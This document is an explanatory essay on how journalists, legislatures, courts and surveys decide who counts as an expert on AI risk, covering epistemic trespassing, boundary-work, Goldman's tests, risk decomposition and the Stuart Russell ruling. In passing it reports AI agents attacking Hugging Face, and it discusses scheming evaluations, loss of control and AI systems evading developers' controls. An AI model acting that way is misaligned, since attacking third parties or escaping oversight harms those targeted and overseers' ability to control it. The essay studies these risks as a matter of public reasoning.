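# Who Counts as an Expert on AI Risk: How Journalists, Legislatures and Standards Bodies Choose, and How Disciplines Dispute It

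## What expertise on AI risk means and which disciplines claim it

Expertise on AI risk is knowledge that bears on whether artificial intelligence systems will cause serious harm, how, and how much. Public argument has centred on three areas. The first is cyberattacks, since AI models can find and exploit software flaws for attackers as well as defenders. The second is biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could guide someone through work that used to take years of laboratory training. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers never intended and people cannot stop or correct it. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend.

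No profession covers all of AI risk, and no degree or licence certifies expertise in it. A reporter asking about an AI-assisted epidemic might hear from a machine-learning researcher who has tested the model, a virologist who has barely used it, and a scholar of terrorism who has neither trained a model nor worked in a laboratory. Each knows something the others don't, and each will be asked questions they can only guess at. Newsrooms, legislative committees and standards bodies need a way to identify those questions.

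### Competence inside a field and outside it

Under a usable definition from the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), someone is an expert in a field at a given time only if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer the field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. Experts in this sense can be wrong, and they can say that nobody knows. Ballantyne separates this competence from social standing. When people call someone an expert on a whole discipline, or an "AI expert," they normally mean that the person has social standing.

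In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by spending more than three decades among its physicists, which he discusses in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. Credentials are a poor guide to either kind. Collins and Evans re-examined the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, who knew things about their flocks and hills that government scientists needed but neglected when fallout from Chernobyl reached the area.

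The distinction matters for AI risk because hearings and interviews consist of talk. A policy researcher who has spent years among virologists may explain their work better than most virologists can. That skill is useful, but it is weak support for a claim about which step in growing a virus beginners fail at, since people mostly learn that by growing viruses themselves.

Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when someone competent in one field passes judgment in another where they lack competence. His best-known example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer and the common cold. Researchers tested these claims and did not find the effects. Ballantyne doesn't object to people investigating questions outside their field, only to their answering them confidently.

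Much of Ballantyne's paper concerns a less obvious form of trespassing, which occurs when people answer hybridized questions, those that require evidence or skills from two or more fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Ballantyne argues that people who answer such questions will often lack competence in at least one of the fields involved, and so trespass without noticing. Whether an AI model could help a small group start an epidemic is a hybridized question. Very few people can test a language model, culture a virus and judge a terrorist group's intentions, so nearly everyone who gives a confident overall answer is trespassing in at least one field.

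Ballantyne doubts that trespassers can usually defend themselves by arguing that their skills carry over to the new field, citing psychological research on how learning transfers between settings. In one study, Brazilian children who calculated correctly while selling snacks in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. He recommends that people either become competent in the second field or give confident answers only to the part of the question that falls within their own. They can also speak conditionally ("if the virologists are right about X, then Y follows") or work with a colleague from the other field who can test the answer.

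Not everyone accepts that trespassing is a vice. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne never shows it to be bad for society on balance, and a handful of embarrassing cases cannot settle how often outsiders are right. Levy and Varley take a middle position in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassing can be justified more often than most philosophers have allowed, provided trespassers also know how and to whom they should defer. That seems the better standard for AI risk, because a rule against trespassing would exclude almost everyone from the discussion.

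### Boundary-work

Members of a discipline have their own reasons to argue about who belongs in it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists describe science to the public. He used the term boundary-work for their habit of crediting science with selected qualities in order to classify a rival activity as non-science. One example is John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian Britain. Tyndall presented science as empirical and practically useful when he was contrasting it with the work of the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he was contrasting it with the work of engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to scientists. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science has all of these qualities and Tyndall was choosing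 the ones that excluded whichever rival he faced.

Gieryn lists three goals that boundary-work serves, and adds that the same style of argument can separate disciplines within science.

Expansion means claiming authority in an area where another profession already has it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes technical reports by two independent research firms on how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In producing these reports, people who study AI models were doing work that security investigators regard as theirs. This would become boundary-work if they went on to claim that they do it better.

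Monopolization, which Gieryn's later writing calls expulsion, means defining rivals inside a field as outsiders. Edinburgh's anatomists did this to phrenologists in the early nineteenth century. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does something similar in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), where he sorts people who doubt AI risk under headings that include "Non-Experts" and "Wrong Experts". By "Wrong Experts" he means accomplished AI researchers who do not work on safety.

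Protection of autonomy means keeping regulators out of a profession by placing the blame for harm elsewhere. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, the machine-learning researcher told a United States Senate forum that government should regulate applications of AI but not the underlying technology, just as it regulates medical devices and weapons but not electric motors. A 1982 panel of the National Academy of Sciences, one of Gieryn's own cases, made a similar distinction between basic research and its military uses.

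Skeptics also make Yampolskiy's charge against safety researchers. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records their argument that many leading safety researchers do not write code and are therefore unqualified to judge AI risk. It replies that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand that pandemics are dangerous. The reply is fair about the size of the harm but leaves open who can judge how likely it is. As with Tyndall, each camp has chosen a test of expertise that its own members pass.

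Even the meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. According to the paper, many safety researchers would probably agree with this view if asked, yet they often speak and act as though some of that research is marginal to the field or outside it. A committee that invites "AI safety experts" therefore adopts someone's view of what the field includes.

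People who call a rival the wrong kind of expert may still be right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and found that many did not know the basic concepts of alignment. But someone still has to check whether the particular person lacks the evidence or skill needed to answer the question.

### What each discipline usually knows

ML safety researchers study how machine-learning systems fail, deceive or cause harm. They know how to draw out a model's capabilities and how training shapes its behaviour, but most have no hands-on experience of breaking into a company's network or growing a pathogen. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of misaligned models that rely on human-like descriptions need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Two researchers interviewed for Transformer's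 *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* agreed that behavioural and cognitive scientists typically get more training in the kind of experimental design that could improve tests for scheming, which is an AI system's covert pursuit of a goal. An ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), described a community with close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of groupthink. The opinions of two witnesses from that community may therefore not be fully independent.

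Infosec practitioners attack, defend or investigate computer systems for a living. They know which attacks intruders use, which are often more mundane than the ones they could use, and which defences work in a badly run organisation. They are less likely to know how to test the full capabilities of a new model or what the next one will be able to do. Their experience also dates quickly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attackers keep adapting to new defences, so risk models built on past data soon become outdated.

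Domain scientists work in the field where the harm would occur. A virologist, for example, knows where experiments fail and how much practical skill published protocols leave out. That training doesn't cover what a persistent user can get from a language model, or who might want a weapon. Some domain scientists also claim a say in governing the technology. According to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, its researchers joined more than 100 other senior scientists in pledging to avoid research likely to cause overall harm. The pledge leaves scientists to judge which research that is.

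Social scientists and ethics researchers study how people and institutions use AI systems and who is harmed. They can say whether users trust a wrong answer or whether an organisation will follow its own safety rules, but they seldom have first-hand knowledge of a model's internals or of attack techniques. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), one participant said AI safety did not yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation, and another said "the safety groups have money and presence". This lack of acceptance is odd, because the most direct way to find out whether a model helps attackers is an experiment on human subjects that compares people who have the model with people who don't.

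Forecasters assign probabilities to future events and score their predictions against what happens. Good forecasters know how to use base rates, how to combine many opinions and how confident to be. They mostly rely on other people for their knowledge of subjects such as viruses or neural networks, so gaps in that knowledge carry over into their forecasts.

### Splitting a risk claim into steps

Hardly anyone is competent on every part of a question that spans several disciplines, so choosing an expert starts with breaking the question up. For example, the claim that AI will help someone commit a catastrophic attack involves at least five steps, and different people know about each.

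| Step | What someone has to settle | Who usually knows most |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do in skilled hands | ML safety researchers |
| Uplift | How much more an attacker achieves with the model than with other available means | Infosec practitioners or domain scientists, with social scientists to run the comparison |
| Attempt | Whether anyone would try, and how often | Scholars of terrorism and crime, intelligence analysts, infosec practitioners who track attackers |
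| Defences | Whether safeguards would stop the attack | Infosec practitioners; biosecurity and public-health specialists |
| Harm | How much damage a successful attack would do | Epidemiologists, economists, operators of the systems under attack |

Loss of control fits the list less well because the "attacker" is the AI system itself. The attempt step then concerns the aims the system acquired in training, and uplift does not apply.

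Risk modellers already break risk into components. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses the risk from misuse as *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attacks a year, *P* the probability that an attack succeeds and *H* the expected harm from a successful attack. *P* is the product of the probabilities of success at each stage of the attack, given that the earlier stages succeeded. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the number of attackers from how often they attack, sets a baseline for a world with little or no AI use, and then estimates what AI adds. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated this uplift for one of its scenarios.

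An example with invented numbers shows how splitting a risk estimate into steps helps someone choose an expert. Suppose one expert estimates the risk of an AI-assisted attack by a particular group over the coming year. She puts the probability that the group attempts an attack at 0.2, the probability that an AI model then gives it decisive help (help without which it would have failed) at 0.1, and the probability that defences fail after that at 0.5. Her overall figure is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. A second expert accepts her first and third numbers but puts decisive help at 0.5, and gets 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

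Writing out the two estimates shows that the experts agree about the group and the defences, and that the fivefold gap comes entirely from the middle number. A news story would present them as a moderate and an alarmist. A terrorism scholar could not resolve their disagreement, because it is not about the group. If the experts accept the same test results for the model, they must differ over what the group would have lacked without it. That is a question for a virologist if the attack is biological, and for an infosec practitioner if the target is a company's network. If they differ over what the model can do, the question is one for an ML safety researcher.

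Agreement can mislead in the same way. A third expert who puts the probability of an attempt at 0.04, of decisive help from the model at 0.5 and of failed defences at 0.5 reaches the same total as the first expert, 0.01, although the two disagree about both the attackers and the model. The last step is to multiply this probability by the harm. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, a probability of 0.01 means 100 expected deaths. An expert who doubts the 10,000 figure is raising a separate question, probably one for an epidemiologist.

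Ng's Senate statement applies the method and shows how easily one person ends up supplying every estimate. To illustrate how to estimate the risk that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years, he puts the chance of a leading system going rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1 percent, the chance of other AI systems failing to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 percent, and the chance of it gaining the means to do so at less than 1 percent. The product of these limits is one in ten million. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. The first estimate is close to his own field, but the third depends partly on safeguards around nuclear weapons, which are outside it. The second should assume that a leading system has already gone rogue, and if its developers missed the fault, other systems built by similar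 methods may share it. Ng was more careful about biological weapons. He consulted biologists and reported that most seemed to think making a weapon would remain hard even with AI.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that when a risk is split into stages, their probabilities multiply, so even very large uplift in finding information may barely raise the chance of success while the physical stages stay very difficult. An ML safety researcher can therefore be right that a model has become far better at answering biology questions, and a virologist can be right that the danger has hardly changed. Evidence about one stage can also be mistaken for evidence about another. In *AI fears hasten calls for regulation*, Gonzalez (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. That disclosure bears on whether anyone would try, but it does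 not establish that the models helped.

Splitting the question has limits, because a product of this kind covers only one route to disaster. An attacker who fails by one route may try another, so the total risk is larger than the risk from any single route. The numbers also depend on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that evaluators should report uplift separately for different groups of users, because a lone actor still faces the physical work while an organised group can pool skills and equipment. Ballantyne also warns that a sub-question may itself be hybridized. Uplift plainly is, because measuring it takes someone who can get the best out of the model and someone who knows what the attacker could have done without it, and they are rarely the same person.

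## How to tell whether a claimed expert knows the subject

A reporter can break a risk claim into steps to work out which kind of specialist to call, but this won't help her judge whether a particular virologist is competent, or which of two virologists to believe when they disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts* (2001) how someone who knows too little to answer a question can judge people who claim to know the answer.

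Goldman counts people as experts in a domain if they hold far more true beliefs about it than most people do and have the skill to work out answers to new questions. He also concedes a weaker sense, in which an expert thoroughly knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. For much of AI risk, people can check only for this weaker kind of expertise. Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI systems will escape human control, so nobody can show that their belief about it is true. A committee can still find out who knows the experiments and the objections to them.

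Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments rival experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. But if one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and he does not rebut hers, the novice has some evidence that she knows more, even without being able to tell whether her rebuttals are correct. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching or practice in debate. People who argue about AI risk in public have usually heard the standard objections many times, so their fluency is probably a poor guide to how much they know.

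Other statements are exoteric, meaning that an outsider can check them. A reporter can find out in an afternoon whether the experiment a witness cites included a comparison group, or whether the percentage she quotes appears in the survey she names. A witness who misdescribes a public document deserves less trust on matters that only specialists can check.

Agreement among experts seems a safer guide, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Suppose expert X believes some hypothesis *H*. In Bayesian terms, the weight of X's opinion depends on a likelihood ratio:

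P(X believes *H* | *H* is true) ÷ P(X believes *H* | *H* is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the listener multiplies this by another ratio:

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) ÷ P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y would agree with X as readily when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time, as long as that figure is the same whether or not *H* is true.

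In a hypothetical case, a listener starts with even odds on *H*, and X is four times as likely to believe *H* if it is true as if it is false. Learning that X believes *H* raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If a second expert, who is twice as likely to agree with X when X is right as when X is wrong, also agrees, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. Agreement from a hundred followers who would have agreed whether X was right or wrong leaves the probability at 80 percent.

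When a second expert agrees with a first, the listener needs to ask how the second reached that opinion and what they checked for themselves. The agreement adds weight if the second expert ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none. Goldman points out that two people in the same field may never have influenced each other and still have taken their views from the same third person. This is a real worry in AI safety because of the close-knit networks that Ahmed and colleagues described there, but machine-learning researchers who dismiss the subject may also have learned to do so from one another.

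Goldman treats a credential as a special kind of agreement, in which established members of a field certify that a newcomer has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The credential is therefore about as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge. He cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental-health professions as evidence that a field can have many credentialed members but little proven expertise.

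For AI risk, this test works better on some steps than on others. A doctorate in virology, or a decade spent investigating break-ins, is good evidence of competence on the steps those fields cover. Alignment researchers still dispute which methods are sound, including tests for scheming, so a degree or long experience in alignment is weaker evidence. A chair in computer science shows that other computer scientists respect the holder's work on computing, but that work may have nothing to do with how AI systems fail.

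An expert's interests are often easier to look up than anything else on Goldman's list. He thinks a novice with no other evidence should trust the expert who has no evident reason to give a biased answer.

### The test in American courts

Judges in the United States use a written test to decide which experts a jury may hear. From 1923, under *Frye v. United States*, they asked whether the principle behind scientific testimony had gained "general acceptance" in its field, which is close to Goldman's test of agreement. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of several considerations, which also include peer review and whether the theory can be tested.

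The present version is *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), part of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Its latest amendment took effect in December 2023 after six years of committee work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the committee's reporter. A witness can qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education." The side calling the witness must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods reliably applied to the case. Most of the rule therefore concerns how the witness reached a particular opinion, and these qualifications determine only whether the witness may give opinions at all.

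In March 2026 a federal judge in California applied the rule to a witness on AI risk. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had broken charitable commitments to him by pursuing profit. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. OpenAI's lawyers moved to exclude him and called him a "prominent AI doomer" in their motion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. At the hearing they accepted his academic credentials but argued that his opinions lacked an adequate scientific basis and were really his personal views, Local News Matters reported.

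In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified, then ruled separately on each of his four opinions. She let him testify that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks without further progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks. She excluded his fourth opinion, that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody adequately addressed them.

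The judge objected to Russell's use of other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction. OpenAI had complained that these were unsourced hearsay he had not analysed. Its lawyer told the hearing that Russell had determined the risk to be 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which would compound to between 10 and 26 percent, but Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the cited probabilities as his own opinion. Quoting an earlier case, the judge wrote that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay." She also found that, to the extent Russell's opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

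The judge did not find that the risk was imaginary, or that Russell was the wrong person to discuss it. In the same order, she considered an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. That estimate was also fairly bold, but she found that Wazzan had adequately explained how he reached it, and wrote that the issue was not whether the court agreed with him.

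Her ruling on incentives is harder to reconcile with a strict idea of expertise. The incentives of companies and governments are a subject for economists and political scientists at least as much as for computer scientists. OpenAI complained that the opinion rested on Russell's "say-so," but the judge accepted it because of his experience in AI, his policy work and his evidence of massive private investment. Russell may have been trespassing by Ballantyne's standard, but courts give long experience a lot of weight.

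Russell testified in the spring for Musk's side, which paid him $5,000 an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He told jurors about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, and said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage. Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Shortly before Russell took the stand, she instructed that he not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

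When a witness quotes a probability, journalists and legislators can ask, as the judge did, whether the estimate is the witness's own and how the witness arrived at it. They have no jury to protect from prejudice, so they would be wrong to treat the ruling as a reason to keep catastrophic risk out of an article or a hearing.

### Who counts as an expert in a survey

Probabilities attributed to "AI experts" often come from surveys, where an expert is anyone who was on the researchers' list and chose to answer. The list, or the rule for drawing it up, is called the sampling frame.

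Machine-learning researchers often use the word "expert" without defining it. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers that described building a machine-learning system and mentioned experts or non-experts in their titles. Of these, 51 gave no explicit definition of expertise, and for 29 papers Díaz and Smith could not infer one either. The rest mostly relied on education or profession, and less often on years of work experience. In one paper, the "experts in biology" who evaluated a system were three graduate students and an undergraduate. The review searched only titles, so its sample is limited, but it gives readers good reason to ask who the experts were when an AI company reports that its model matches them.

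Surveys of opinion on AI risk usually define their experts, but in quite different ways. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had published AI papers and compared their answers with polls of the British public. It also describes several earlier surveys, including those by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, the Pew Research Center, and Luye Bao and colleagues. The oldest survey in the table below was conducted in 2012–13 and reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The newest, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

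| Survey | Who counted as an expert | Answers analysed | Response rate | A result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | People at conferences on AI theory and AGI, members of a Greek AI association, the 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% (10% to 65% by group) | Mean 18% chance of an existential catastrophe if human-level AI arrives |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at major AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | About 15% | Median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
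| Pew, 2025 | Authors and presenters at AI conferences, living in the US | 1,013 | – | More optimistic than the public, but like the public wanted more regulation |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI papers in the Web of Science database | 2,352 | 8% | 41% saw both high risks and high benefits |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2026 | Authors of AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv, 2020–24 | 4,260 | 7.6% | 3% were most worried about existential risk |
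| MIT, 2026 | A panel of academics, corporate risk staff, safety-institute staff and policymakers | 272 | – | 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years |

A newspaper could use the last two rows to report either that hardly any experts worry about the end of the world or that experts see a serious chance of catastrophe by 2030. Both reports would be roughly accurate, but they would describe different people answering different questions.

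MIT defined catastrophe broadly enough to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. An expert could therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent while thinking mainly of fraud. The panellists were also estimating what would happen if organisations took no further AI-specific measures against the risks. Many of them work on AI risk or its governance for a living, which makes them better informed than a typical AI author and probably more worried.

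O'Donovan and colleagues found less emphasis on existential risk when they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Their coders sorted the replies into about 50 categories. Existential risk got 3.4 percent, but even the largest category, malicious use, got only 10.6 percent. The coders counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0 percent. If no reply fell under both headings, the two together would have ranked fourth, just above job loss. The result is evidence about priorities and doesn't contradict the probabilities that Grace and colleagues collected, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction could reasonably name misinformation as their greatest worry.

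O'Donovan and colleagues have other objections to that earlier survey. They note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and they argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. The warning about false precision is fair, but their own question doesn't measure how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is, which a legislator may well need to know.

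Among the researchers, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or equaled its risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. But both groups chose the same top three from a list of harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public polls dated from 2023. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, and their views of AI may have changed since.

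Müller and Bostrom's survey is too old to be a good guide to current opinion, but it best illustrates how the choice of whom to survey affects the answer, because they gave the same questionnaire to four groups. They asked respondents to assume that AI able to do most human jobs would someday exist, and to give the probability that its long-run effect on humanity would be "extremely bad," meaning an existential catastrophe.

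| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

The survey's "experts" would have put the chance of catastrophe at 24 percent if it had invited only participants in the AGI conferences, and at 6 percent if it had invited only members of the Greek association. The choice of whom to invite can by itself change the answer by a factor of four.

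Response rates also affect the result. Weighting each group by the number who answered gives (43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 17 percent, close to the 18 percent that Müller and Bostrom published. But people from the AGI conferences were more than six times as likely to answer as members of the Greek association. Weighting each group by the number invited corrects for that. Using the same answers, it gives (88 × 18 + 111 × 24 + 250 × 6 + 100 × 8) ÷ 549 = 12 percent, which is almost a third lower.

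Even the 12 percent figure is right only if the 379 people who didn't answer would have given the same average as the members of their group who did. The overall figure drops to about 9 percent if they would have given half that average, and rises to about 19 percent if they would have given twice as much. Either is possible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time," and people who find the subject silly may often do the same. Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI to arrive later, but they are too few to settle much.

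Recent surveys have larger samples but lower response rates, and a larger sample does not correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors to take their survey. The 7.6 percent response rate they report corresponds to the number who started it. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited, and acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

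### Track records

Goldman suggests that a claimed expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence of whether that person's beliefs tend to be right. A novice may be unable to assess a statement when it is made but able to check it later, which Goldman describes as a change from esoteric to exoteric. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone repeatedly makes claims of this kind and they turn out to be true, a novice who has learned no astronomy can infer that the person knows something about it. Success counts for more when a question has many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves this way can vouch for others, especially people they trained.

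This test works for some parts of AI risk. An infosec practitioner may have predicted which kinds of attack AI would make easier, and an ML safety researcher may have predicted when models would pass a certain exam. Public predictions with a date and a number are better evidence, because people remember their successes better than their failures. The test doesn't work for the worst outcomes. There has been no AI catastrophe to check predictions against, and nobody would be left to check them if AI caused human extinction.

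The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get round this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered another team's reasoning. Since nobody could score forecasts for 2100 in time to pay a prize, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

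The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent, about an eightfold gap. The groups argued for months, with money on offer for being persuasive, but this did little to narrow the gap. How the experts were recruited matters here too, because the institute found some of them through organisations that work on existential risk.

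The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and the institute later scored the forecasts whose dates had passed. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. Both had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts' median forecast for this had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035.

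That miss is a reason to distrust any low estimate of risk that depended on AI progressing slowly. A journalist can ask a skeptical forecaster whether their estimate depended on this, and whether they have revised it. But a low estimate could also rest on confidence in human defences, or on doubt that a capable system would have any motive to kill people. A wrong forecast about a mathematics contest is little evidence against those reasons. The accuracy check tested people on capability and left the other steps in the earlier breakdown mostly untested. The same limit applies to forecasts of biological risk, because someone can predict a model's test scores correctly and still misjudge what a terrorist group could do in a laboratory.

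Waiting will not help much either. If humanity reaches 2100 without AI having caused its extinction, someone who put the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent will have given this outcome a probability of 99.62 percent, and someone who said 3 percent will have given it 97 percent. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.03, so three-quarters of a century of survival would hardly favour one forecaster over the other. Smaller events that should be more common if the pessimists are right, such as AI systems evading their developers' controls and doing limited damage, could show much sooner which view is more accurate, provided that both sides say beforehand how many they expect.

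## How to weigh employment, funding and privileged access

Most of the evidence that could show whether pessimists or skeptics are right about loss of control is inside AI companies, where only their staff and a few outsiders they let in can see it. Goldman advises trusting the expert with no evident reason for bias, but a listener who applied this strictly would hear only from people who have not seen the evidence.

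### The case for insiders and the case for outsiders

Insiders have information that nobody else can get. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report stated this with less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as plausible. The difference became public because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read the private version.

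External tests also come late. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model shortly before release misses some of the worst risks. A company's staff may already have been using the model for months, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors that use. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than such tests would reach. When it published this, Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company), so it stood to gain if people agreed. But anyone can check the argument against the timing of the attack without trusting Apollo.

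Warnings from insiders who speak against their employer's interest deserve extra weight. Suppose a company would publish a warning with probability 0.9 if a danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, since warnings also attract attention. For a listener who starts with even odds, the company's warning raises the probability of danger only to 60 percent. Suppose one of its engineers, who would risk her job by speaking out, would do so with probability 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. For the same listener, her warning alone would raise the probability from 50 to 91 percent.

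That calculation assumes the listener picked the engineer in advance. If one in 1,000 employees would raise a false alarm, a company with 5,000 employees will have about five who do. So the fact that someone inside a large company is worried means little by itself, and a reporter needs to know what that person saw.

The case for outsiders is that people with no shares in a company and no job there to protect have less reason to overstate or understate the risks of its products. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Such warnings can impress customers and investors, and they can support a request for rules that rivals would find harder to meet. Reassurance can also benefit a company. *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at an expected valuation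 of more than $2 trillion and gave its safety measures a lot of space in its presentation to investors.

Privileged access matters more for some steps in a risk claim than for others. It matters a great deal for judging what an unreleased model can do or whether it has tried to evade its developers' controls, but much less for judging whether a terrorist group would attempt an attack or how far an epidemic would spread. An engineer at an AI company has no special evidence about the last two questions, and a virologist or a scholar of terrorism loses little by not seeing the company's internal data.

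### What to ask each kind of source

A reporter should first ask current employees whether they worked on the system in question or only heard about it from colleagues. She should also ask whether they own shares in the company and whether its press office arranged or approved the conversation. An employee who speaks without permission takes a risk that an official spokesperson does not. But an anonymous employee may also be trying to win an internal dispute, so it is useful to check the account with someone on another team.

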